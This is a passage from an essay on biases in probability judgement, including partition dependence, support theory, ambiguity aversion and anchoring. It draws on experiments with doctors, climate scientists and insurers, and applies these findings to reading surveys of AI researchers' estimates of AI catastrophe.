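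*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. The researchers described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list plus three more diagnoses. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should sum to 100%.

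"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the last four entries on the long one. The doctors gave it 50% on average, but gave those four entries a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. Making the answers sum to 100% didn't solve the problem, because the doctors still divided the total differently depending on the list.

In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had been admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each of them judged one of four outcomes, and the averages were:

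| Outcome | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

There are two reasons to doubt that the doctors took a question about an outcome as a hint that it was likely. The researchers had told them that other physicians were judging other outcomes. Also, 149 medical students in Toronto each judged the probability either that the same patient would survive his hospital stay or that he would die during it. Their average answers were 78% for survival and 21% for death, which sum to 99%, as support theory predicts. If the questions had acted as hints, both averages should have been higher.

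Linear insensitivity alone cannot explain the Tel Aviv total of 164% if the experts' answers for an event and its complement would have added up as well as the students' did. On the straight line, no answer can be below τ, and the lowest average was 14%, so τ is at most 0.14. If an event and its complement sum to 100%, then 2τ + σ = 1, and four exclusive outcomes sum to 4τ + σ = 1 + 2τ, which is at most 128%. Even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the Tel Aviv total was 134%. The obvious candidate for what else raised the total is the way the outcomes were described.

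The effect also appeared in decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to another group of medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions.

Unpacking an event into examples can also lower its judged probability if the examples are far-fetched. A question that illustrates "AI catastrophe" with its least convincing scenarios might therefore get lower estimates than one that gives no examples.

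### Counting the categories

The number of categories a question offers may also influence the probabilities people give. A question's partition is the way it divides the possible outcomes into categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that people start by giving each of *n* categories the same probability, 1/*n*, and then adjust too little for what they know. The equal starting probabilities are called an ignorance prior, and the resulting bias is called partition dependence.

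We can write the answer for one category as a weighted average,

answer = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)P,

where λ is the weight on the ignorance prior. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, used an average of this kind and added the pull of the respondent's earlier answers.

A question with two categories, "happens" and "does not happen", makes this the same straight line as before, with τ = λ/2 and σ = 1 − λ. So partition dependence and insensitivity without aversion give identical answers to a yes-or-no question. They differ when the number of categories changes. Take λ = 0.35, which is invented, and the same three catastrophes with a 1% chance each:

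| How the survey asks | Answer per catastrophe | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about any of them | n/a | 19.45% |
| Three separate yes-or-no questions | 18.15% | 54.45% |
| One list: three catastrophes and "no catastrophe" | 9.4% | 28.2% |
| One list: three catastrophes and three good outcomes | 6.5% | 19.45% |

The expert's beliefs are the same in every row, but whoever writes the survey can raise the total by splitting up the catastrophes or lower it by splitting up the good outcomes.

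The first evidence came from fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system could fail. A chapter on partition dependence in *Experimental Business Research Volume III* recounts how Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1978 asked people to judge the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed specific causes, such as a dead battery, from the tree, the probability of those causes should have moved to "all other causes." Some of it went instead to the causes still listed. The researchers thought people tended to forget causes they weren't shown.

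Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely different business schools were to come first in *Business Week*'s next rankings. People gave no higher a probability to "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" than to "a school other than Wharton". But when each school had its own category, the total rose significantly. This is hard for support theory to explain too, since it predicts that naming the schools is enough to raise the probability. Its supporters could reply that everyone was already thinking of Harvard and Stanford, so naming them added little support.

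Training in probability did not protect people. The same chapter reports an experiment on members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession includes eliciting probabilities from others. They estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one range for anything above, and the other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. A similar experiment asked MBA students, who had studied probability and decision trees, whether two stock indices would end the year at 4,000 or below. The table shows the median answers when the target was one category and when it was several, with the weight λ that would produce the difference:

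| Respondents and target | As one category | As several categories | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts: over 1,000 members | 12% (prior 20%) | 27% (prior 80%) | 0.25 |
| MBA students: NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (prior 25%) | 50% (prior 75%) | 0.5 |
| MBA students: Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (prior 25%) | 75% (prior 75%) | 1 |

The students knew a fair amount about the NASDAQ but nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answers for the Jakarta index were exactly the ignorance prior. Knowledge of the subject therefore reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It is unclear which case AI experts most resemble, because they know a great deal about AI but much less about the frequency of an event that has never happened.

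A question's wording can also suggest a partition even when the question lists no options. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The median answers were 30% and 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

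In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated this and several related studies with 603 Americans. The medians for Sunday were 24% and 15%, a smaller effect than in the original study. The effect also appeared for most of the other judgements, but not for a question about which of 30 companies' shares would rise most. Wording had no detectable effect when people chose between a sure payment and a risky one. The researchers also asked everyone for the probability that each event would not happen. In nine of ten comparisons, they found no evidence that the two probabilities failed to sum to 100%.

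Experts are usually asked whether an AI catastrophe will happen by some date, which suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 50%. Asking which of several futures is most likely would suggest a lower starting point for each.

### Attempts at a remedy

Redelmeier and colleagues recommended that doctors unpack every broad category and compare possibilities at the same level of detail, but they did not test whether this helped. For AI, following this advice would mean describing futures without a catastrophe as carefully as futures with one. The answers would be more balanced, but they would still depend on how many futures of each kind someone chose to describe.

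More knowledge reduces the bias to some extent. In a study by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, people saw grey or black shapes on a screen, then estimated how often each shape or colour had appeared. With four shapes and two colours, the estimates leaned towards a quarter for shapes and a half for colours. When people saw the objects more often and for longer, the bias fell significantly but did not disappear. Experts cannot learn about AI catastrophe through repeated observation in this way.

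Asking for a lower and an upper probability doesn't avoid the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two experiments in which untrained participants gave ranges that depended on how the possibilities were divided.

Prava and colleagues used statistics to estimate the biases and remove them from the answers. This correction is risky when the true probability is small. If an expert gives 9.4% to one of four categories and λ is 0.35, the corrected probability is 1%. If λ is really 0.30, it is 2.7%, and if λ is 0.40, it is −1%, which is impossible. An analyst would need to know each expert's λ very accurately to tell a belief of 1% from one of 3%.

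### What each account predicts

Ambiguity aversion alone can make the probabilities of separate scenarios add up to too little or too much. Suppose an expert is sure that the total chance of catastrophe is 3% but has no idea how it divides among three scenarios, so the belief interval for each runs from 0% to 3%. A maxmin expert would value a bet on each scenario at 0%, for a total of 0%, but would value a bet on "any of the three" at 3%. Under a quadratic score, the same expert would report 3% for each scenario, for a total of 9%, but would also report 3% for "any of the three".

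| Account | An event and its complement | Separate questions about the parts of an unlikely event |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion only (maxmin), bets | 100% or less | Sum to the whole or less |
| Aversion only (maxmin), quadratic score | 100% | Sum to the whole or more |
| Einhorn and Hogarth's formula | Below 100% if β < 1, 100% if β = 1, above if β > 1 | Sum to more than the whole |
| Insensitivity only | 100% | Sum to more than the whole |
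| Insensitivity and aversion, bets | Below 100% | Sum to more than the whole if τ is positive |
| Support theory | 100% | Usually sum to more than the whole |
| Partition dependence | 100% | Sum to more than the whole |

If the probabilities for the parts of a catastrophe add up to more than the probability of the whole, almost any of these accounts could be right. It is more informative if someone's probabilities for catastrophe and no catastrophe sum to less than 100%, because neither support theory nor partition dependence predicts that. If those two sum to 100% but the parts still add up to too much, a researcher has to vary the question to tell the accounts apart. Naming examples within a single category should raise its probability under support theory, but not under partition dependence. Under both accounts, splitting a category into several should raise its total probability. If the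 cause is insensitivity to ambiguity, the excess should shrink when people learn the odds.

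## Do experts show these effects, and what else could cause them?

Most of the evidence comes from students, doctors and the general public, who don't forecast long-term dangers for a living. In the experiment closest to the case of AI, climate scientists bet on a quantity from their own field.

### Climate scientists betting on their own subject

Millner and colleagues questioned 29 scientists about climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Each scientist first gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their probability distribution, which are the values they thought the true figure had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Their answers resembled those of 14 other experts in a survey published in 2010.

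The scientists then chose between bets on their own answers, with prizes of $50. Suppose that a scientist's 50th percentile was 3°C. The scientist faced three choices:

1. $50 if a red ball comes out of an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls, or $50 if a blue ball does.
2. $50 if climate sensitivity is above 3°C, or $50 if it is below 3°C.
3. $50 if a red ball comes out, or $50 if climate sensitivity is above 3°C.

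A scientist who stands by the 3°C answer should be indifferent in the first two choices. All four bets then have a 50% chance of winning, so the scientist should be indifferent in the third choice too. If they prefer either side in the third choice, no single set of probabilities can explain their choices, just as with Ellsberg's urns. The researchers used more complicated bets for the 5th and 95th percentiles, with urns to match. They also gave everyone Ellsberg's own problem, to see who reacted to unknown odds in general.

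| | Inconsistent on at least one climate bet | Consistent on all climate bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent on Ellsberg's urns | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Consistent on Ellsberg's urns | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 5 | 24 | 29 |

Nine scientists (31%) made inconsistent choices on Ellsberg's urns, and five (17%) did so on climate sensitivity. The researchers attributed the low rate on the urns to mathematical training.

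Inconsistent climate bets could be mistakes, but if ambiguity caused them, they should be more common among the scientists who also reacted to the unknown urn. Of those scientists, 33% made an inconsistent climate bet, compared with 10% of the others. If the two kinds of inconsistency were unrelated, a result at least this strong would occur about 8% of the time (P = 0.083).

The link grew stronger from the lowest percentile to the highest, and for the 95th percentile alone it reached P = 0.045. There is a physical reason to expect this, since temperature records constrain the upper end of climate sensitivity less than the rest of its range. The stronger link at the high percentiles matters most for AI, because a catastrophe is also at the poorly understood end of the range of outcomes.

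Scientists who gave a wide range for climate sensitivity were not significantly more likely to bet inconsistently than those who gave a narrow one (P = 0.574). A wide range is therefore a poor sign of ambiguity. Someone can think many outcomes are possible and still be confident about the odds of each, as with a roulette wheel.

The comparison depends on three people. If one of them had bet consistently on climate, the rates would have been 22% and 10%. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious alternative to the one the researchers used, gives P = 0.16 for the same table. The 0.045 is also the lowest of three P values, one for each percentile, and checking more results makes it more likely that one falls below 0.05 by chance. Because the 17% comes from only 29 people, the true rate among similar scientists could be anywhere from about 6% to 36%.

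This is reasonable evidence that some experts bet inconsistently on their own subject, but weak evidence that ambiguity is the reason. It also doesn't show whether ambiguity changes the probabilities experts state, or by how much, because a scientist could give an honest 50th percentile and then dislike betting on it.

The effect could be larger or smaller among AI experts than among climate scientists. Millner and colleagues deliberately chose one of the most studied quantities in climate science, and expected more ambiguity about less familiar ones. By that argument, there should be plenty of ambiguity about AI catastrophe. But Henkel cites experiments in which people preferred to bet on subjects where they felt competent. Consistent with this, six of the nine scientists who reacted to the unknown urn did not react that way to climate sensitivity. AI researchers who feel competent in their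 subject might likewise accept bets about it readily, even with little evidence about the odds.

### Negotiators and insurers

Larger samples exist for people who use experts' probabilities to make decisions. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Of these, 43 were negotiators, and most of the others were researchers or represented non-governmental organisations. They could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball, although only one in fifty would play for real money. Each person compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns:

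| The other urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 24 | 41 | 15 |
| One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |

In the last comparison, 57.5% were averse to ambiguity, compared with 70% of 189 university students who faced the same choice.

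The coin-toss urn helps explain why. It gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, so anyone who avoids it may be having trouble with two-stage odds. Of the 58 people who were not indifferent to the unknown mix, 24 were indifferent to the coin toss, so this trouble can't explain their choices, though it might explain those of the other 34.

Berger and Bosetti also divided the participants by how well they had used statistical climate forecasts in an earlier task. The more skilled group was more likely to treat the coin toss as an ordinary 50% chance (67% against 35%), but it was no less likely to react to the unknown mix (79% against 68%, not a significant difference). This counts against the idea that mathematical training protected the climate scientists, although they probably had far more training than the average delegate.

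The urn with two experts resembles the public argument over AI, in which well-qualified people contradict each other. About half of the participants avoided that urn, and 34 of those 41 also avoided the unknown mix. However, all of these bets involved even odds and a possible gain, so we can't infer from them how the same people would treat an unlikely disaster.

Insurers price unlikely disasters as part of their job. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurance professionals in the United States, nearly two thirds of them actuaries, to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Each damaged home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two risk-modelling firms estimated the annual chance of damage. Either both said 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other said 2%. Each participant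 saw all three kinds of advice, each for a different hazard.

Average premiums for a one-year contract were 25% higher when the firms agreed on a range, and 30% higher when they disagreed, than when they agreed on 1%. The researchers concluded that insurers are averse to ambiguity.

The researchers chose 1% as the baseline because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but expected losses depend on the ordinary average, which is 1.25%. An insurer who was neutral to ambiguity and gave the two figures equal weight would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and with the usual percentage margin would charge a 25% higher premium. That 25% accounts for the entire average increase for the agreed range, and leaves about 4% for the disagreement.

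Cabantous and colleagues repeated the analysis after subtracting expected losses, and still found significantly higher charges under ambiguity. But they gave the expected loss as $1,125, which is too low. The median premiums support their conclusion better. They were between 50% and 92.5% higher under ambiguity, a larger increase than averaging 0.5% and 2% can produce. Many insurers probably did charge extra for ambiguity, but the averages don't reliably show how much.

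Even a clear result would concern the price of protection, not how likely the insurers think a claim is.

The evidence is less clear on whether disagreement between experts is worse than shared imprecision. Cabantous and colleagues found no significant difference overall. Insurers charged 8% less for house fires when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range. They charged more for floods and hurricanes, but not significantly. Gajdos and Vergnaud's *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* describes an earlier experiment by Cabantous, which found that professional actuaries were averse to conflicting advice.

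Engineering students in Paris had the opposite reaction to an unlikely loss. They named the sure loss that would be as bad as the risk of losing a hypothetical €1,000. When two experts both put the chance at 10%, the average answer was €146. When both said "0% to 20%", it rose to €221, but when one said 0% and the other said 20%, it fell to €102. The students probably gave more weight to the expert who said 0% because that expert sounded certain. If AI researchers read each other's forecasts this way, a colleague who dismisses the danger outright may influence them more than one who gives a cautious range.

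### Does insensitivity come from ambiguity?

The studies of climate scientists, negotiators and insurers did not measure likelihood insensitivity, the effect that would most inflate small probabilities. Henkel's experiment with bets on the weather measured this insensitivity and tested whether ambiguity causes it. Almost all of the 126 participants were students, and Henkel analysed the answers of 113.

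The three events were a fall of more than 1.8°C in average temperature from one day to the next, a rise of more than 1.8°C, and anything in between. Participants could win €10 by betting on any one or two of these events. Henkel measured participants' matching probabilities in steps of five percentage points. The days were less than a week away in half of the questions and about eight weeks away in the other half.

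The three events cover every possibility, so their probabilities sum to 1 and average one third. Those of the three pairs average two thirds. A person who responds fully to likelihood should therefore value the pairs a third higher than the single events. Henkel's index of insensitivity measures how far someone falls short of this:

*a* = 3 × [1/3 − (*m*₂ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₁ is the average matching probability for single events and *m*₂ is the average for pairs. The index is 0 if the difference is one third, and 1 if the person values everything alike. It doesn't matter which events the person thinks likely, because each event appears once alone and twice in a pair.

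Participants set their belief intervals with a slider that ran from "absolutely imprecise" to "absolutely precise". When the weather was further off, the average interval widened from 27 to 45 percentage points and the index rose from 0.46 to 0.66. A second way of dividing the temperatures gave almost the same result. The index rose by 0.47 in the quarter of participants whose intervals widened most and did not rise in the quarter whose intervals changed least. Ambiguity aversion stayed about the same, and the average participant was slightly ambiguity seeking.

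This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two traits, because the same people became more insensitive when Henkel made the events harder to predict. But the index and the width of the interval typically differed by about 0.3, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the simplest model of the link predicts that they are equal. A wide interval therefore suggests that an expert may be insensitive, but an analyst can't use its width to calculate the right correction.

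The slider may also have measured something other than ambiguity. A person who calls their guess imprecise may mean that they don't trust their own thinking, rather than that the odds are unknown.

### Rival explanations

Henkel modelled the slider on one designed by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber. They attribute insensitivity to cognitive uncertainty, or doubt about which choice is best. According to Henkel's summary of their theory, people who feel this doubt move towards a default answer. This can happen even when the odds are known.

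A researcher could therefore give AI experts problems with known odds that are hard to work out in the head, such as the chance that ten tosses of a fair coin all come up heads (about 0.1%). If experts overestimate these chances by as much as they seem to overestimate AI risks, cognitive uncertainty is enough to explain both. If they judge the known odds accurately but their answers about AI still bunch together, ambiguity is a better explanation. Matching probabilities, unlike plain survey answers, partly avoid this problem because they compare two bets, and a habit of misjudging known odds affects both.

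A respondent who writes "50%" may mean "I have no idea" rather than a probability. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. Some people seemed to be using "fifty-fifty" to express this uncertainty. The excess appeared when people had to supply their own number, but not when they could choose from a scale with explicit options.

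A few such answers can greatly distort an average. If 90 experts say 2% and ten write 50% to mean "I don't know", the average is 6.8%, although the median is still 2%. *What can we learn from the fifties?* warns that treating these answers like any others will bias the overall statistics. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, looked at ways to redistribute the excess 50% answers over other probabilities.

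If a survey of AI experts has a spike at 50% with a blank box but not with a list of options, the phrase "fifty-fifty" is responsible. Insensitivity should remain in both formats, and should also affect answers far from 50%. Asking people what they meant is more direct. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances.

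The "don't know" answers are still a sign of ambiguity, since these respondents admit they can't put a number on the event. But the answers don't show whether the respondent would avoid a bet on it, and an analyst should not read them as a belief of 50%.

### Errors, round numbers and anchors

Random error can look just like insensitivity once a researcher averages the answers. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but one time in five stops concentrating and gives a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. Over many repetitions, the average answer is

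0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

A person whose answers follow the straight line from the previous section, with τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.8, would give the same figure every time. Smaller errors also raise the average, because an answer near 1% has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. An expert who is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low would average about 5% instead of 1%.

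Researchers can distinguish random error from insensitivity by asking the same question again, since only random errors change from one time to the next. They can also check whether anyone gives a higher probability to AI killing everyone than to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by the same date. Such an answer suggests random error, because killing everyone includes killing a tenth. An insensitive person may give the two events almost the same probability, but has no reason to call the larger one more likely.

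von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, used reversals of this kind to separate error from attitude. They offered 2,177 Dutch adults €20 bets on the Amsterdam stock index, in up to six rounds between 2018 and 2021. The average matching probability was 36% for a gain of more than 10% over six months and 36% for a loss of more than 5%. For a bet that paid in either case it was only 42%, far below the sum of 72%.

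Many people's choices contained reversals, which no amount of aversion or insensitivity can explain. The reversals were most common when people thought the narrower event had happened nearly as often as the wider one, where a small error is enough to change the order. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore estimated the size of each person's errors together with their aversion and insensitivity. Insensitivity was still substantial in most of the data.

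The participants fell into four groups, each making up 20% to 30% of the sample. One group behaved almost as if the odds were known. Two were highly insensitive; one of these was also averse to ambiguity, and the other slightly preferred it. The last group chose so erratically that its answers revealed little about its attitudes. Its members were the oldest, least educated and least numerate. The first group was the most educated and numerate, so AI experts probably resemble it more than they resemble the last group.

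In one round, the participants also bet on the temperature of the coming winter. Their aversion and their tendency to make errors carried over from the stock market to the weather, but their insensitivity did less so. To learn how insensitive experts are about AI, a researcher would therefore have to ask them about AI rather than rely on bets about shares.

Rounding is a simpler problem. Experts who think that 0% means "impossible" may refuse to say it, and may also find 0.2% absurdly precise. If they say 1% instead, eight separate scenarios with a chance of 0.2% each will add up to 8% instead of 1.6%. Bets can also round small chances up. In Henkel's lists, the first known chance after 0% was 5%, and Henkel recorded the midpoint of the step at which people switched, so an event that someone thought had a 1% chance would have been recorded as 2.5%. This error hardly mattered for the weather,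 but it would matter for a rare catastrophe.

To test for rounding, researchers can offer a finer scale that includes options such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Experts who were only rounding will spread out over the new options, and their probabilities for separate scenarios will add up better. Experts who are insensitive to differences in probability will still give similar answers for events they believe have very different chances. The scale must not suggest that the answer should be small, because that would bias experts toward low probabilities.

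Published figures can also act as anchors. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 1%, but has just read that a Nobel laureate says 10%, might give that figure 30% of the weight and answer 3.7%. After years of publicity, experts may cluster around 10% because it has become the usual figure to quote. Partition dependence is similar, but the anchor comes from the number of answer categories.

A researcher can detect anchoring by showing experts different figures at random before asking for their estimates. If the experts who see 20% give higher answers than those who see 2%, the figures are influencing them. Ambiguity attitude alone would not cause this difference. But experts may reasonably shift towards a well-informed colleague's estimate, so it is better to use figures they already know, because reminding them gives them no new information. A 2022 forecasting tournament also provides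 evidence on anchoring.

### Who answers, and what they believe

Self-selection can raise a survey's average without distorting any individual answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 experts believe the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the other 900 believe it is 1%. The average across all 1,000 is 2.9%. If 40% of the worried experts return the questionnaire but only 10% of the others do, 40 worried and 90 unworried experts will take part, and the survey's average will be 6.8%.

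Selection is easy to separate from ambiguity attitude because it can't make one person's answers inconsistent. If an expert's probabilities for three catastrophes that can't occur together add up to more than their probability that one of the three will happen, the cause must lie in how that person answers. If everyone's answers are consistent but the average looks too high, a researcher should find out what nonrespondents think, for example by paying a random sample of them to reply.

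Experts may also simply believe what they say. An expert who has weighed the evidence may conclude that the chance of catastrophe really is 10%, and an estimate isn't suspicious just because it is neither tiny nor close to 100%. Even a cluster of such answers may just mean that people with the same limited evidence reached similar conclusions.

An expert who sincerely believes that the probability of catastrophe is 10% should give 90% to "no catastrophe", and their probabilities for separate catastrophe scenarios should add up to 10%. Their matching probabilities, which are measured with bets, should also be 10% and 90%. Insensitivity would show up in the scenario probabilities, and aversion would show up in the matching probabilities. If an expert passed all of these tests, ambiguity attitude would no longer be a good explanation of their 10%, although they could still be wrong about AI,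 or have taken the number from a famous colleague and come to believe it. 24 of the 29 scientists passed the betting part of such a test on climate sensitivity.

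## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Nobody seems to have offered AI researchers bets like the ones the climate scientists faced, but thousands of them have answered plain questions about AI catastrophe. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A journal article with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, followed in October 2025 and added a smaller survey from 2022. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, also ran a 2024 round and wrote in late 2025 that its results were "coming soon". Many respondents may have changed their minds since the 2023 survey.

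### A narrower danger with a higher median

The survey had three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
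| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one form of it. Yet the median estimate for extinction from losing control was twice as high. In 2022, the medians were also 10% for losing control and 5% for AI advances in general.

The doubling makes the difference look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% until half the group says 10% or more, then jump to 10%. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%. The means are more informative. They differ by 3.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap in 2022 was 4.8 points, but the groups had only 149 and 162 respondents, so chance is a more plausible explanation for it.

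Researchers were randomly assigned to the questions, so differing beliefs between the groups are unlikely to explain the 2023 gap. If every researcher would have given the narrower question an answer no higher than the broader one, its mean should have been no higher either. Some researchers must therefore react to the wording in a way that breaks the rules of probability, unless they understood the questions differently. But each researcher saw only one of the questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The gap could arise from everyone adding about three points for loss of control, or from one researcher in ten adding 32. Someone who saw the questions side by side might also notice the problem and correct it.

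A common reading of the survey depends on answers being coherent across wordings. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reasons that if the median is 5% for extinction within 100 years, the typical researcher must put the chance of extinction at any time at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% for loss of control implies at least 10% for AI in general, but the researchers who answered the general question had a median of 5%.

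Support theory can explain the reversal, since naming a specific cause may bring more evidence to mind. Likelihood insensitivity can't, because it doesn't change the order of two answers. The reversal may not reflect a bias, though, since some respondents may have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a premise and given the probability of extinction if humans do lose control. That probability could well be higher than the chance of extinction from AI in general.

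The 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and left the median unchanged. A researcher who expects any catastrophe to come this century should give nearly the same answer with or without the limit, so the small difference doesn't necessarily mean that respondents ignored the limit.

### Five outcomes that must add up to 100%

Every respondent also saw a question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes. An ignorance prior would give each outcome 20%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people:

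| Outcome | Median | Mean | Mean minus 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | +3 points |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | +9 points |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | +1 point |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | −2 points |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | −11 points |

Three of the five means are within three points of 20%, but this is weak evidence of an ignorance prior, because five people who were each certain of a different outcome would also produce five means of exactly 20%. It is harder to explain the medians this way, and three of them are within five points of 20%, but the median for the outcome that matters most here is the furthest from 20%.

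The earlier formula for partition dependence, answer = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)P, limits how large the bias can be. With five categories, people give every outcome at least 20% × λ unless they consider it impossible. At least half of the researchers gave "extremely bad" 5% or less, so their λ was at most 0.25. Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes in a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers and, according to Grace and colleagues, found a median of 2% for the worst one, which implies that λ was at most 0.1 for at least half of that group.

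Comparing the two formats gives the stronger sign of partition dependence. "Extremely bad" should include everything covered by the general extinction question, and respondents rating it could assume that very capable AI would arrive. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, unless weaker AI is more dangerous. But the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the extinction question.

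Partition dependence predicts a gap in this direction, because a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50% and a list of five pulls them towards 20%. If both means follow the formula,

16.2% = 50% × λ + (1 − λ)P and 9% = 20% × λ + (1 − λ)P.

Subtracting one from the other gives λ = 0.24, close to the 0.25 implied by the experiment on decision analysts. The average belief P would then be about 5.5%.

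This is neat, but it would not be a safe correction to apply to the published figures.

 

Anyone with a λ of 0.24 would answer the yes-or-no question with at least 12% unless they thought extinction impossible, yet at least half of the respondents said 5% or less. A minority would have to account for most of the effect. In the 2022 survey, the means were 15.7% for the extinction question and 14% for "extremely bad", which gives a λ of only about 0.06, and partition dependence should not vary that much from one year to the next. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because the extinction question came at the end, after others that had made respondents think about the dangers of AI.

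### All tasks and all occupations

The survey asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by 2116. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

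Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who forecast occupations had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off.

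The question format also made a large difference. Half of the researchers gave the probability of a milestone within a set number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until the milestone reached a set probability. For all tasks, a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Insensitivity alone shouldn't cause this, because it would not change an answer of 50% or the date that goes with it.

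These comparisons are between groups, but Grace and colleagues also checked each person's answers for consistency. They discarded answers from 206 people, about 7% of those who forecast milestones, because the probabilities they gave fell as the deadline moved later. (The article elsewhere gives the number as 196.) Like the reversals in the Dutch stock-index bets, these answers point to mistakes or misread questions rather than an attitude to ambiguity.

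### A survey at a Harvard lecture

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a much higher median. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Before and after the event, 89 people answered a version of the general extinction question by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

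Several things other than ambiguity could explain why these answers are so far above the researchers' 5%:

- The audience had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys.
- Most of them were not AI researchers. Ten described their knowledge of the arguments as "expert level".
- The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".
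- AI had advanced a great deal in the two and a half years since the researchers' survey.
- They chose from labelled ranges, whereas the researchers wrote their own numbers.

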